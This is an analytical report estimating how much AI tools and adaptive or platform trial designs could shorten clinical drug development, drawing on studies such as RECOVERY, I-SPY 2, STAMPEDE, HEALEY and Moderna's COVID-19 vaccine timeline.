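AI support can make chart review more accurate without clearly saving time. Ravi Parikh, Likhitha Kolla and colleagues tested it in a randomised comparison of chart review for cancer trials, published in *Nature Communications*. Staff with AI support reached 76% accuracy, against 71% for staff working alone, according to a post by Parikh in OncoDaily's *Ravi B. Parikh*. Winship Cancer Institute reports that AI support did not significantly shorten the review, and that AI working alone was less accurate than people. Parikh estimates that the improvement in accuracy would let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients a week, but the study used old records and nobody enrolled as a result. Mendel.ai, an AI company, paid for the study.

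*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an earlier randomised study with nearly the opposite result. In that study, by Guido and colleagues, staff with AI were about as accurate as staff alone but much faster. Guido is also one of Parikh's co-authors.

Other teams have found large time savings. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, 2025) reports that AI explanations cut the review of difficult charts from 20 minutes to 43 seconds. TrialGPT 2.0 cut clinicians' screening time by 55%. The time saved may depend largely on whether staff reread the whole chart or only check the AI's reasons. If they reread everything, the AI can improve their answers but can't save them much work.

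How much AI adds also depends on how many eligible patients the staff already find without it. *Translating evidence into practice* compared an adapted version of the original TrialGPT with manual screening of 55 patients. The reported percentages correspond to the AI finding 9 of the 11 eligible patients and the staff finding 4. The exact figures mean little with so few patients, but a hospital that misses more than half of its eligible patients has much more to gain than one that misses a tenth.

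Time saved reviewing patient charts shortens a trial only if staff use it to find more participants. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review from August 2026, calls recruitment the most mature use of AI in running trials, but notes that nobody has yet shown that the time savings from the original TrialGPT carry over to routine work at trial sites.

### Keeping participants on treatment

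AI might also reduce the number of people a trial has to recruit, by simulating part of the control group or by getting more participants to take the drug. Yin and colleagues describe a schizophrenia trial in which a remote monitoring system kept non-adherence to between 8% and 10%, whereas rates of 39% to 50% are usual in trials and ordinary care.

If people who skip the drug get no benefit, 40% non-adherence reduces the average effect to 60% of its full size. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so the trial needs 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many people as one with perfect adherence. At 10% non-adherence, it needs only 1.2 times as many. Reducing non-adherence from 40% to 10% would therefore cut the trial's size by more than half, which could save more recruitment time than faster screening. However, the schizophrenia figures compare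 different groups of patients, so the monitoring may not explain the whole gap. Knapen and colleagues found no studies that used AI to predict who would drop out of a clinical trial.

### Start-up, monitoring and documents

Evidence for the other parts of running a trial is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell the tools. Opening trial sites takes 166 days in the average Phase 3 trial. ConcertAI says its software cuts site selection and activation by 25% to 50% and whole trials by 10 to 20 months, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Halving the start-up stage would save less than three months, so most of the claimed saving would have to come from elsewhere. ConcertAI expects to avoid about half of the changes companies make to trial plans after a trial has begun. It may be right that these changes are costly, since 76% of trials need at least one, but it has not published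 a test of its claim.

According to a National Cancer Institute presentation, delays in starting American trials come from handovers between companies, incomplete paperwork, staff turnover and slow replies to questions. AI could check whether paperwork is complete before anyone sends it, but it can't do much when a hospital loses its trial coordinator.

Once a trial is running, monitors visit hospitals to check that the trial data match the patients' records. In August 2026 the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development estimated how much time a programme could save by using an AI agent to help with this work. Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* put the saving at about 10 weeks for a cancer programme, as did GEN. Medable, which sells the agent, put it at about 18 weeks in *New Tufts CSDD analysis finds AI agents can deliver* (2026), as did PharmaVoice. The longer figure matches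 the sum of the components, which are 109 to 119 days from faster enrolment and about two weeks from closing the database sooner.

The estimate comes from a model of one product. Medable supplied the time savings, and the Tufts researchers combined them with their own data on cancer trials to work out what the savings were worth. Nearly all of the time saved comes from enrolment, but Medable did not explain in its announcement why a monitoring agent would bring in patients almost four months sooner. Tufts and Medable have promised a peer-reviewed paper later in 2026. Medable's chief medical officer told PharmaVoice that they had not modelled other diseases.

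AI can also help classify patients' medical events. In many trials, a committee of doctors reads the records to decide whether an event counts as, say, a hospital stay for heart failure. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a test on 1,597 possible events from DELIVER, a heart failure trial. The AI judged the clear cases and passed the rest to people, which cut the manual work by 84%. The drug's estimated effect was almost the same with either method (hazard ratios of 0.76 and 0.77).

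In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, a language model agreed with the reference judgement 92.3% of the time, compared with 83.4% for four junior doctors. AI already looks ready for this kind of work, but using it saves little calendar time because a committee can judge most events while the trial is still running.

*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on summaries of animal and laboratory results, which form part of an application to begin human testing. The AI drafted the summaries for two old applications in 3.7 and 2.6 hours. Experienced writers estimated that the same job would take a person about 100 hours. The researchers work for Weave, which sells the software, and for Takeda, the drug company whose applications they used.

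The drafts were not ready to send. An assessor gave them 70% and 78% for quality and found wrong numbers, invented conclusions and summaries three to five times too long. Eser and colleagues also report that the drafts left out a required analysis of the dose formulation every time. Their definition of a critical error includes this omission, yet they say there were no critical errors.

The software used a 2024 model, and newer models would probably write better drafts. Even a perfect draft could save at most the 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one writer's work. It would save no calendar time if the company was still waiting for an animal study to finish.

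### Savings in calendar time

None of these studies measured how much sooner a new treatment reached patients. The table applies each result to the average Phase 3 trial unless it gives another unit. Every figure in the third column is an inference.

| Use of AI | What researchers measured | Possible calendar saving | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts (Mass General Brigham) | Enrolment 1.79 times as fast | 224 days; 25 to 350 given the uncertainty | Every site lacks time to read charts, and suitable patients don't run out |
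| Emails to oncologists (Mazor and colleagues) | No detectable change in enrolment | None; about 110 days at most | Other hospitals resemble Dana-Farber |
| Support for chart reviewers (Winship Cancer Institute) | Better accuracy, no significant time saved | None shown | – |
| Site start-up (HIT Consultant) | Nothing; a company's claim | 42 to 83 days | The claim is true |
| Monitoring (Medable) | Nothing in a controlled test; a model | 10 or 18 weeks per cancer programme | The company's time savings hold elsewhere |
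| Judging outcomes (Aggarwal and Bhatt) | 84% less manual work | Part of the 57 days of close-out | The trial is waiting for the committee |
| First drafts (Eser and colleagues) | About 3 hours, against an estimated 100 | Up to 2.5 weeks per application | Nothing else is holding up the application |

The 224-day saving applies only to trials that follow each participant for a set time. In an event-driven trial, patients who join early contribute events while others are still enrolling. Faster recruitment leaves less time for these events to occur before enrolment ends, so researchers have to wait longer afterwards. When events are rare and happen at a steady rate, the extra wait cancels half of the saving, leaving 112 days.

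If the Mass General Brigham result held in every Phase 2 and Phase 3 trial, and recruitment took up the same share of both phases, saving 224 of the 1,476 days from final plan to finished report would shorten each phase by 15%. Those two phases take 53 of the baseline programme's 117 months, so patients would get the drug about eight months earlier and the whole programme would be 1.07 times as fast.

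A much more optimistic case also includes the largest claimed speed-up for site start-up and assumes that AI makes close-out, analysis and writing instantaneous. The average Phase 3 trial would then take 964 days, which is 1.5 times faster. If Phase 2 shrank by the same proportion, the whole programme would take a little over eight years, which is 1.19 times faster. Most of the remaining Phase 3 time would be 284 days of recruitment and 462 days of treatment and follow-up after the last enrolment.

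Faster screening could matter more for trials that struggle to enrol patients. Trials that overrun take 1.5 to 3 times as long to enrol as planned, so a 1.79-fold speed-up would bring some of them back to their original schedule. It could also allow some of the roughly 8% of cancer trials that now close for lack of patients to finish and produce results.

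## Results from adaptive and platform trials

Researchers can also save time by changing how a trial works. An adaptive trial changes its design by pre-set rules as its results come in. A platform trial is a standing trial that tests several treatments under one protocol, adding and dropping them over time. Statisticians worked out most of these methods long before today's AI, so past trials give a fair idea of how much time the methods save without it. ICH, the body that coordinates drug rules between countries, acknowledges in its draft *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) that adaptive designs have "high potential" to speed up drug development without lowering standards.

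### Stopping early

In the simplest kind of trial, nobody compares the two groups until the last participant has finished. If researchers plan interim analyses, an independent committee compares the groups several times before then. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early if the treatment clearly works or has almost no chance of succeeding.

Each extra look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers declare success whenever the measured difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They will be wrong 5% of the time if they look only once, at the end, but about 14% of the time if they take five evenly spaced looks, because the difference drifts at random as people join and could pass 1.96 at any of them.

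The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look. Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule sets the threshold at 2.41 standard errors for each of five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule is very strict at first and then relaxes, with thresholds of 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. Both rules keep the total risk of a false positive at 5%. Under the second rule, the trial needs at most about 3% more people, because the last threshold is close to 1.96.

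A trial designed to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations needs 784 people without interim looks. With the O'Brien–Fleming rule, it needs up to 806, but it will stop after about 640 on average if the effect is as large as expected. If the effect is twice as large as expected, the average falls to about 380. A trial of a very good drug can therefore end sooner even if nobody predicted how good the drug would be, which supports Amodei's argument about strong drugs. These savings are calculated as if each person's result were available as soon as they joined.

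Trials stopped early for benefit tend to overestimate it, because a trial is more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better. In 2010 Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 such trials with 424 others on the same questions and found that treatments looked considerably better in the trials stopped early. The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, so the bias is mainly a reason not to stop very small trials early.

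### Shifting patients towards better treatments

Researchers can also change the odds of getting each treatment during a trial. If drug A seems to be doing better than drug B after 100 patients, the next patient might have a 70% chance of getting A. This appeals to patients, and it seems like it should also give an answer sooner.

Assigning more participants to the better-performing treatment usually doesn't reduce the number of people a two-arm trial needs. If a share p of N participants gets one treatment, the variance of the measured difference is σ²/(Np(1 − p)), where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within each group. This is smallest when p is one half. A trial that needs 784 people with equal groups needs 882 if it splits them two to one, and 1,225 if it splits them four to one. In the four-to-one trial, 245 people get the worse treatment instead of 392, but the trial has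 to recruit 56% more people.

An extreme example is a 1985 Michigan trial of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, in newborn babies with failing lungs. The trial's rule raised each new baby's odds of getting whichever treatment was doing better. Eleven babies got ECMO and survived, and one got ordinary treatment and died. Many doctors were unwilling to rely on a single control patient. A later British trial of 185 babies, in two groups of almost equal size, confirmed that ECMO saved lives.

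The statisticians Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin argued in 2011 that shifting allocation has little to offer in two-arm trials. Donald Berry, who helped design I-SPY 2, replied that the method is more useful in trials with several arms. Assigning fewer patients to poor treatments leaves more patients for comparing the best treatment with the control, as long as the control group keeps its share.

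### Joining Phase 2 and Phase 3

A company normally finishes Phase 2, analyses the results, plans Phase 3 and then sets up trial sites at hospitals again. A combined trial runs both phases under one protocol. It might begin with four doses and a control group, drop the three least promising doses after an interim analysis, and keep enrolling patients at the same hospitals.

Running the two phases as one trial removes the gap between them. In IQVIA's figures for 2024, all the gaps in a programme added up to about 17 months, so this could save at most that much time. The trial may also need fewer people, because patients from the first stage count in the final analysis. If the first stage has 100 people per arm and the final comparison needs 392 per arm, the second stage has to add only 292 per arm. The actual reduction is somewhat smaller, because the dose chosen after the first stage probably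 did well partly by luck, and the analysis has to correct for that.

The gap between Phase 2 and Phase 3 is sometimes useful. Researchers learn from Phase 2 which patients respond and whether they are measuring the right outcome, and a team that goes straight to Phase 3 has less time to notice a mistake.

### Sharing a control group

Suppose researchers want to test five treatments for the same disease, and each comparison needs 392 people per group. Five separate trials would need five treatment groups and five control groups, or 3,920 people. One trial with a shared control group would need six groups, or 2,352 people, which is 40% fewer.

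Enlarging the control group reduces the total number of participants a little further, because every comparison uses it. It works best at about √5, or 2.2, times the size of each treatment group, which brings the total down to 5.2n. As the number of treatments grows, the reduction in participants from a shared control of size n approaches half.

The time saved depends on how many patients are available. If 100 suitable patients join each month, the five separate trials would take 39 months to fill and the shared trial would take 24. But a company that had all the patients to itself could fill a two-arm trial of its own drug in eight months. Sharing a control group therefore allows more drugs to be tested in a given time, but it can delay the results for an individual drug.

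If a shared control group does unusually badly by chance, all five treatments will look good at once. If each comparison has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance that at least one of five useless treatments will appear to work approaches 23%. Statisticians disagree about whether to correct for this, since nobody would demand a correction if five companies ran five separate trials.

### RECOVERY in COVID-19

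The best-known success is RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19. Its organisers at the University of Oxford enrolled the first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after they drafted the protocol. They randomly assigned patients to usual care or to one of several drugs and counted how many died within 28 days.

On 5 June, 11 weeks after the start, the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine didn't help. Of the patients who got it, 27.0% died, compared with 25.0% of those who got usual care. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, helped. Of the 2,104 patients who got it, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who got usual care. The benefit was largest for patients on ventilators, of whom 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% with usual care. Patients who didn't need oxygen got no benefit.

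By March 2022 the organisers had reported on ten treatments. Four reduced deaths, though one did so only in patients who had not yet made their own antibodies.

Adaptive statistics were only a small part of why the dexamethasone result came quickly. The organisers closed the dexamethasone group because they judged that about 2,000 patients were enough, not because the results had crossed a formal stopping boundary. The trial was fast because the outcome was measured at 28 days, thousands of patients were arriving at 176 hospitals, and doctors had to fill in only short forms. A two-arm trial in the same hospitals might have found the benefit of dexamethasone just as fast. The platform let the organisers test other drugs at the same time without setting up a new trial for each one.

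### Two cancer platforms

I-SPY 2 has tested drugs for high-risk early breast cancer in the United States since 2010. Patients take a drug before surgery, and about six months later pathologists check whether any invasive cancer is left. Patients are more likely to get drugs that are doing well against their type of tumour, though about a fifth get standard chemotherapy. A drug "graduates" when the statistical model gives it at least an 85% chance of success in a 300-patient Phase 3 trial.

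One of the first treatments to graduate from I-SPY 2 was a combination of veliparib and carboplatin, which was given to only 72 patients and compared with 44 controls. In one aggressive type of tumour, the researchers estimated that the cancer disappeared in 51% of patients on the combination and 26% of controls. A Phase 3 trial with 634 patients then tested carboplatin with and without veliparib. The cancer disappeared in 53% of patients who got both drugs, 58% of those who got carboplatin without veliparib and 31% of those who got neither. I-SPY 2 had found a real effect with very few patients, but it took a much larger trial to show that the effect came from carboplatin and that veliparib added nothing.

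Pembrolizumab, an immune therapy, did better. Only 69 patients in I-SPY 2 took it, and the estimated rates in the same aggressive type of tumour were 60% with the drug and 22% without it. Its maker, Merck, began a Phase 3 trial in March 2017 that eventually included 1,174 patients, and the FDA approved the drug for this use in July 2021. Confirmation and review took more than four years, even though the early result was unusually clear.

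STAMPEDE, a British trial in advanced prostate cancer, started in October 2005 with five experimental groups and one control group. At planned points during the trial, researchers checked whether each treatment was delaying the cancer's return or growth, and continued only the promising groups. In 2011, they stopped enrolling men in the two groups taking celecoxib, an anti-inflammatory drug.

Docetaxel, a chemotherapy, passed every interim analysis. In May 2015 the researchers reported that it raised median survival from 71 months to 81. They had added another drug, abiraterone, in November 2011, and in June 2017 they reported that 83% of men who took it were alive after three years, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Both drugs changed standard treatment. By the time the trial closed to new patients in 2023, it had enrolled nearly 12,000 men and tested about ten approaches, which would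 have been very hard to do in separate trials.

### Seven failures in ALS

ALS is a disease of the nerves that control movement, and most patients die within a few years of their first symptoms. Massachusetts General Hospital leads the HEALEY ALS Platform Trial, which started enrolling in July 2020. In each of the first four groups, about 120 people took a drug and 40 took a placebo for 24 weeks. The researchers then pooled the placebo patients from all four groups, so they could compare the patients on each drug with about 160 patients on placebo.

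That design needed about 640 people for four drugs. Four ordinary trials with 120 people in each arm would have needed 960 and produced slightly less precise results. Participants also had only a one in four chance of getting a placebo, which probably made recruitment easier.

None of the first four drugs worked. The researchers stopped testing zilucoplan early, in March 2022, because it had little chance of succeeding, and reported the last of the four results in February 2023. The next three drugs had also failed by January 2025. Getting seven results in four and a half years is fast for ALS, and it freed patients to try something else, but a good trial design can't produce a treatment if the drugs it tests don't work.

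### How long each answer took

The table gives the time from the opening of each treatment group to the first announcement of its main result.

| Treatment | Trial | Main outcome | Time to result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexamethasone | RECOVERY | Death within 28 days | 3 months |
| Pembrolizumab | I-SPY 2 | Cancer left at surgery, after about 6 months | 19 months |
| First drugs for ALS | HEALEY | Function and survival over 24 weeks | About 2 years |
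| Abiraterone | STAMPEDE | Survival | 5 years 7 months |
| Docetaxel | STAMPEDE | Survival | 9 years 7 months |

All four were platform trials, yet the slowest result took almost 40 times as long as the fastest. Much of the difference is due to the outcome each trial measured and how quickly patients joined.

An adaptive trial can change its enrolment only if results arrive while people are still joining. Suppose recruitment takes 12 months and the primary endpoint is measured 24 months after each participant joins. The first primary result arrives in month 24, a year after the last participant joined. That is too late to drop an arm, change the odds of assignment to each arm or enrol fewer people, however well the adaptation rules are designed.

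If people join at a steady rate over r months and the endpoint takes e months to measure, the share of participants with a result when enrolment ends is 1 − e/r, or zero if e is longer than r. With 12 months of recruitment, a one-month endpoint gives results for 92% of participants and a six-month endpoint for 50%. In the average Phase 3 trial, recruitment takes 508 days and the last participant needs another 462 days to finish. If every participant needs 462 days, 9% will have finished when enrolment ends.

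Interim looks can still help after that. In the example with a 24-month endpoint, half of the participants will have finished by month 30, so a very clear result could end the trial six months early. Researchers can also adapt the trial using an earlier measurement, as they did in STAMPEDE, but then they have to trust that measurement. If AI speeds up recruitment, even fewer results will arrive during enrolment, so smaller savings from adaptive enrolment will offset some of the time saved by recruiting faster.

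### Comparisons with conventional trials

Nobody has randomly assigned drugs to adaptive or conventional trials, so comparisons of the two rely on simulations and on records of trials that differ in many ways. Jay Park and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a platform trial takes longer and costs more to set up than a single two-arm trial, but saves time and money once it has tested several treatments.

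A 2024 review by Alexandra Griessbach and colleagues found 127 randomised platform trials. Fewer than 1% of their arms closed early because of recruitment problems, whereas about 11% of randomised trials in general stop for lack of participants. This comparison somewhat overstates the platforms' advantage, because about a third of them were for COVID-19, at a time when patients were plentiful. Only half of the platforms used adaptive features.

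Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reported in 2021 that only about 5% of the treatment groups in COVID-19 drug trials were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. Many hospitals had run small trials of the same few drugs. Enrolling the same patients in shared trials would have produced far more reliable results.

### Changes over time

Platform trials last for years, and patients and their care change in the meantime, so comparing a treatment with earlier controls can be badly misleading. In RECOVERY's dexamethasone comparison, in spring 2020, 25.7% of patients on usual care died. In its aspirin comparison the following winter, 17% of patients died, both with aspirin and without it. If the researchers had compared the aspirin patients with the spring controls, aspirin would have seemed to prevent a third of deaths.

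Some trials compared each drug only with control patients who could have been assigned to it at the same time. This is the safest way to avoid bias from outcomes changing over time, but it excludes data from earlier controls. I-SPY 2 included earlier controls, and the 181 controls used for pembrolizumab had joined over more than six years. GBM AGILE, a platform trial in the brain cancer glioblastoma, also includes them but adds a statistical model of how outcomes change over time. The model can correct for this change only if its assumptions are roughly right.

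Changing the share of patients assigned to each drug during a trial can also bias the results. If care improves during the trial and more of the later patients get drug A, drug A will look more effective than it is. Researchers can remove most of this bias by comparing patients within each period, though this further reduces precision somewhat.

### What the FDA accepts

The FDA now has fairly detailed advice on these designs, though much of it is still in draft. The most important recent document is the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers start with a prior, a set of probabilities for how well the drug might work, and use the trial's data to update it. They might declare success if

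Pr(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the benefit, a is the smallest benefit that counts and c is the certainty they require, such as 0.975.

The draft describes two main ways to choose the success threshold, c. Researchers who use Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive design can keep the usual limit on false positives. They simulate many trials of a drug that does nothing, count how often it wrongly succeeds, and raise c until that happens in no more than 2.5% of trials, counting all the interim looks together. This limit covers only errors in the drug's favour, so it matches the usual two-sided limit of 5%.

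The other way is for trials that borrow outside information. The company and the FDA can agree to drop the usual limit and interpret the probability directly, so that a 98% probability of benefit means a 2% chance that the drug is ineffective. This makes the prior much more important, and the company has to justify it in advance. The FDA has already accepted some borrowing. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for a recurring gut infection, whose Phase 3 analysis formally included data from Phase 2. The FDA expects Bayesian methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to recruit.

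Some statisticians want to go further. Harrell argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that a Bayesian analysis needs no correction for repeated looks at the data. Trials usually limit the chance of a positive result when the drug does nothing, and that chance rises with every look. A Bayesian analysis instead calculates the chance that a positive result is wrong, given the data, which doesn't depend on the number of earlier looks. Harrell, who advises the FDA, also estimates that in trials of drugs that ultimately failed, researchers could have stopped about a third of the way through and reached the same conclusion.

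The argument is correct if the prior is right. But a company may sincerely believe in its drug while a regulator, who has seen many drugs fail, starts with a more sceptical prior and gets a different probability from the same data. This is a good reason for the FDA to keep the usual limit in most adaptive trials, even if the limit makes the trials somewhat longer.

In September 2025, the FDA published the ICH's general guideline on adaptive designs, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), for comment. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies mostly praised it but objected to having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than an ordinary one. The FDA has also revised its draft advice on master protocols, which cover platform trials. *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*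 (RAPS) reports that a group representing trial sites doubted that the advice was practical for sites.

### SURPASS

On 30 September 2026 the US government announced SURPASS (Simulation-augmented, Real-time Platform Adaptive Seamless Trials), a programme that combines these designs with AI. ARPA-H, an agency that funds ambitious health research, runs the programme. Owens (2026), in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*, reports that winning teams will get funding and support over five years to take drug candidates through experimental trials. Each team must include a drug developer.

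Legal 500's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) describes three technical goals. The first is a trial without separate phases, which teams would plan using simulated patients. The second is analysis that remains valid no matter when someone looks at the data, with smaller control groups. The third is AI agents that handle much of the work of starting and running a trial. ARPA-H is also starting projects to open more trial sites, build a national data system and help patients contribute their own records.

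*HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the government wants clinical development to become a "continuous learning system" and that it is worried about competition from countries such as China and Australia.

The programme manager, Daria Fedyukina, told Owens that the savings were hard to quantify, but she saw no reason not to aim to cut the cost of clinical development tenfold and timelines "in half or more". There are no results yet, as applicants had until 30 November 2026 to submit summaries of their proposals.

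Halving the timeline looks difficult but possible for an average drug. In the baseline programme, human testing takes about 70 months before the application for approval. Removing 17 months of gaps would leave 53. The most optimistic case for AI in trial operations, which combined faster recruitment and start-up with instant analysis and paperwork, would shorten Phase 2 and Phase 3 by about 35%. If all the gaps were outside Phase 1, the two changes would cut human testing to about 40 months, a reduction of 42%. Reaching 35 months would also require smaller trials, overlapping phases or earlier endpoints. The same changes would shorten the timeline less for a cancer drug whose trials have to wait for deaths.

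A tenfold cut in costs seems much less likely. Sharing a control group can at most roughly halve the number of people, so the cost per person would still have to fall about fivefold. Stopping failures early would help, and RECOVERY showed that a trial can be very simple. But a trial of a new drug usually has to collect far more safety data than RECOVERY did for long-used drugs.

Doctors for America, a group of more than 40,000 physicians and medical trainees, is also mainly concerned about safety in its statement *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026). It argues that researchers who enrol fewer people, or replace some of the control group with computer models, may miss rare or delayed harms until a drug is widely used. It also objects that ARPA-H has not disclosed the budget or explained how it will check the models. The point about rare harms is hard to answer because researchers need about 3,000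 people to be fairly sure of seeing a one-in-a-thousand side effect, whatever the stopping rule. Regulators could require more monitoring after approval, but then patients would be taking the drug before anyone knew about the harm.

### What AI adds

RECOVERY, I-SPY 2 and STAMPEDE got their main savings from shared control groups, planned interim analyses and hospitals that were already set up to take part, none of which needed modern AI. The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials relies heavily on simulation, which statisticians already do with ordinary software.

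AI can probably make these designs easier to use. A platform takes a lot of work to set up and its protocol keeps changing, so AI that drafts documents, writes simulation code and prepares hospitals for a new arm could make platforms worthwhile for more diseases. But adding an arm to an open platform already avoids much of the usual start-up time.

A bigger gain might come from choosing patients. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (2025), a manifesto for AI in trials, proposes using AI to identify those most likely to respond to a treatment. If a drug has an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in half of patients and none in the rest, the average effect is 0.2, and an ordinary trial needs 392 people per arm. If AI could identify the responders perfectly, the trial would need only 98 per arm, or 196 in all, and researchers would have to screen about 392 people to find them. Recruitment would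 take about half as long, but each person would need the same follow-up. Real predictions will be less accurate, and the trial won't show whether the drug helps the people it left out.

Researchers have also started to use AI to adapt treatment. In ADAPT, another ARPA-H programme, doctors will change cancer patients' treatment as their tumours evolve. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Clinical trials for ARPA-H’s ADAPT Program set to begin* says machine-learning models will help select the treatments. This could improve each patient's treatment, but researchers will still have to wait to see whether patients live longer.

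Platforms would be most valuable if AI produced many more drugs to test. In a large platform, each extra treatment needs about half as many new people as a separate trial would, so the same number of patients could test up to twice as many treatments. If most treatments failed and researchers stopped testing those halfway through, the platform could test close to four times as many as separate trials without early stopping. A tenfold increase in equally good candidates would still require more patients or some way of choosing which candidates to leave out.

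## Emergency programmes and differences in rules

Records of past drug programmes show how long human testing took, but not how much of that time was necessary. Comparing programmes that ran under different conditions can help to work that out. Governments spend money and change procedures to save time in an emergency, and countries have different rules even in ordinary times. These comparisons are natural experiments, in which nobody assigned the conditions at random, so it is often hard to tell which conditions affected how long testing took.

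### A COVID-19 vaccine in 343 days

The American company Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The FDA authorised it for emergency use 343 days after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. The agency had authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, a week earlier.

| Date in 2020 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 0 | Researchers publish the sequence |
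| 13 January | 3 | NIH and Moderna settle the vaccine's design |
| 24 February | 45 | Moderna ships the first batch for human testing |
| 16 March | 66 | Phase 1 starts, with 45 people at first |
| 29 May | 140 | Phase 2 starts, with 600 people |
| 27 July | 199 | Phase 3 starts, with 30,420 people in the end |
| 16 November | 311 | First interim result, based on 95 cases of COVID-19 |
| 30 November | 325 | Main result, based on 196 cases; Moderna applies for authorisation |
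| 18 December | 343 | The FDA authorises emergency use |

Participants in Phase 3 got two injections of either vaccine or placebo. In the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group had fallen ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases.

Every stage of human testing was far shorter than in the baseline programme. Phase 3 began 4.4 months after Phase 1, compared with 43.8 months in the baseline. Moderna applied for authorisation 4.1 months after that, instead of 25.9, and the FDA's review took 18 days instead of 16.2 months. Ordinary approval, which required longer follow-up, came in January 2022.

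The phases overlapped largely because of government funding. Companies usually wait for Phase 2 results before they pay for Phase 3, because most drugs fail Phase 2. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to developing Moderna's vaccine and buying the first 100 million doses, so the company could start each phase early and manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. NIH also combined four existing networks of trial sites, several of them built for HIV research, which saved the work of finding and preparing new sites. FDA reviewers read data as it arrived, a practice called rolling review.

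An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved three days. The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying how to stabilise the spike protein of related coronaviruses and how to deliver genetic instructions in a vaccine. AI might have shortened that earlier work a great deal.

### What the emergency could not shorten

Participants had to wait 28 days between injections, and researchers counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second one, to give the immune response time to build. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have two months of safety follow-up after their second injection. For a typical participant, the 28-day wait and the two-month follow-up together took about 88 of the 126 days between the start of Phase 3 and the application.

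Even a trial of 30,000 people was too small to reveal a rare side effect. In 2021 doctors noticed that the vaccines made by Moderna and Pfizer sometimes caused inflammation of the heart, mainly in young men. American authorities counted about 41 reports per million second doses among males aged 12 to 29, or about one in 25,000. Only about 15,000 people of all ages got the vaccine in Moderna's trial, so it was unlikely to show a clear sign of the problem.

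Moderna was also one of the fastest of many developers. Emergency funding and rules made great speed possible but did not guarantee it. Novavax, another American company, was promised $1.6 billion by the same government programme and worked under the same emergency rules, but it had trouble with manufacturing, and the FDA did not authorise its vaccine until July 2022.

### Why other diseases are harder

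Moderna's trial accumulated cases quickly because the virus was spreading so fast. Researchers had planned the first interim analysis for 53 cases, but they had 95 by the time they did it. The placebo group had 56.5 COVID-19 cases per 1,000 people per year. If the rate had been one per 1,000, a placebo group of 15,000 would have had 15 cases a year and would have taken six years to reach the 90 placebo cases in that first analysis.

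In 2016, NIH scientists took a vaccine against Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects, from a chosen genetic sequence to a first human injection in a little over three months. They began a larger trial of about 2,500 people in 2017. The epidemic then faded and, despite the faster design and ready organisation, too few participants caught Zika for the trial to show whether the vaccine worked.

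Other diseases lack some of the conditions that sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers knew which part of the coronavirus to target, but they still disagree about what to target in Alzheimer's disease. COVID-19 makes people ill within days of infection, while trials of recent Alzheimer's drugs have had to measure decline over 18 months. Governments are also unlikely to spend billions of dollars on every promising drug before Phase 2 trials end.

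Some of what worked in the emergency could also work for ordinary drugs. If an average programme eliminated the 17 months of gaps between its trials, and the FDA's review took one month, the total would fall from 117 months to about 85. The programme would be 1.38 times as fast, with no change in how long patients are observed.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers under medical supervision instead of waiting for them to become infected naturally. They usually give some of the volunteers a vaccine first.

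A team at the University of Oxford tested typhoid vaccines this way between 2014 and 2016. They randomly assigned 112 healthy adults to one of two typhoid vaccines or a control vaccine. About a month later, 103 of them drank a solution containing typhoid bacteria. The researchers watched them closely for two weeks and treated them with antibiotics. Typhoid developed in 77% of the control group and 35% of those who got the newer vaccine, so the newer vaccine gave about 55% protection.

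A conventional trial of the same vaccine in Nepal enrolled about 20,000 children, starting in November 2017. Over about a year, 38 children in the control group and 7 in the vaccine group had confirmed typhoid, which means the vaccine reduced cases by about 82%. The Oxford study had 24 cases in a control group of only 31 people. Its lower estimate of protection may partly reflect the large dose of bacteria and a broader definition of typhoid.

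The challenge study needed less than 1% as many participants as the Nepal trial, but it did not save a proportionate amount of calendar time. Enrolment in Oxford took more than two years, and the Nepal trial reported its first efficacy results about two years after it started. The challenge study's main benefit was earlier evidence. The World Health Organization's advisers recommended the vaccine in October 2017, before the Nepal trial had enrolled anyone.

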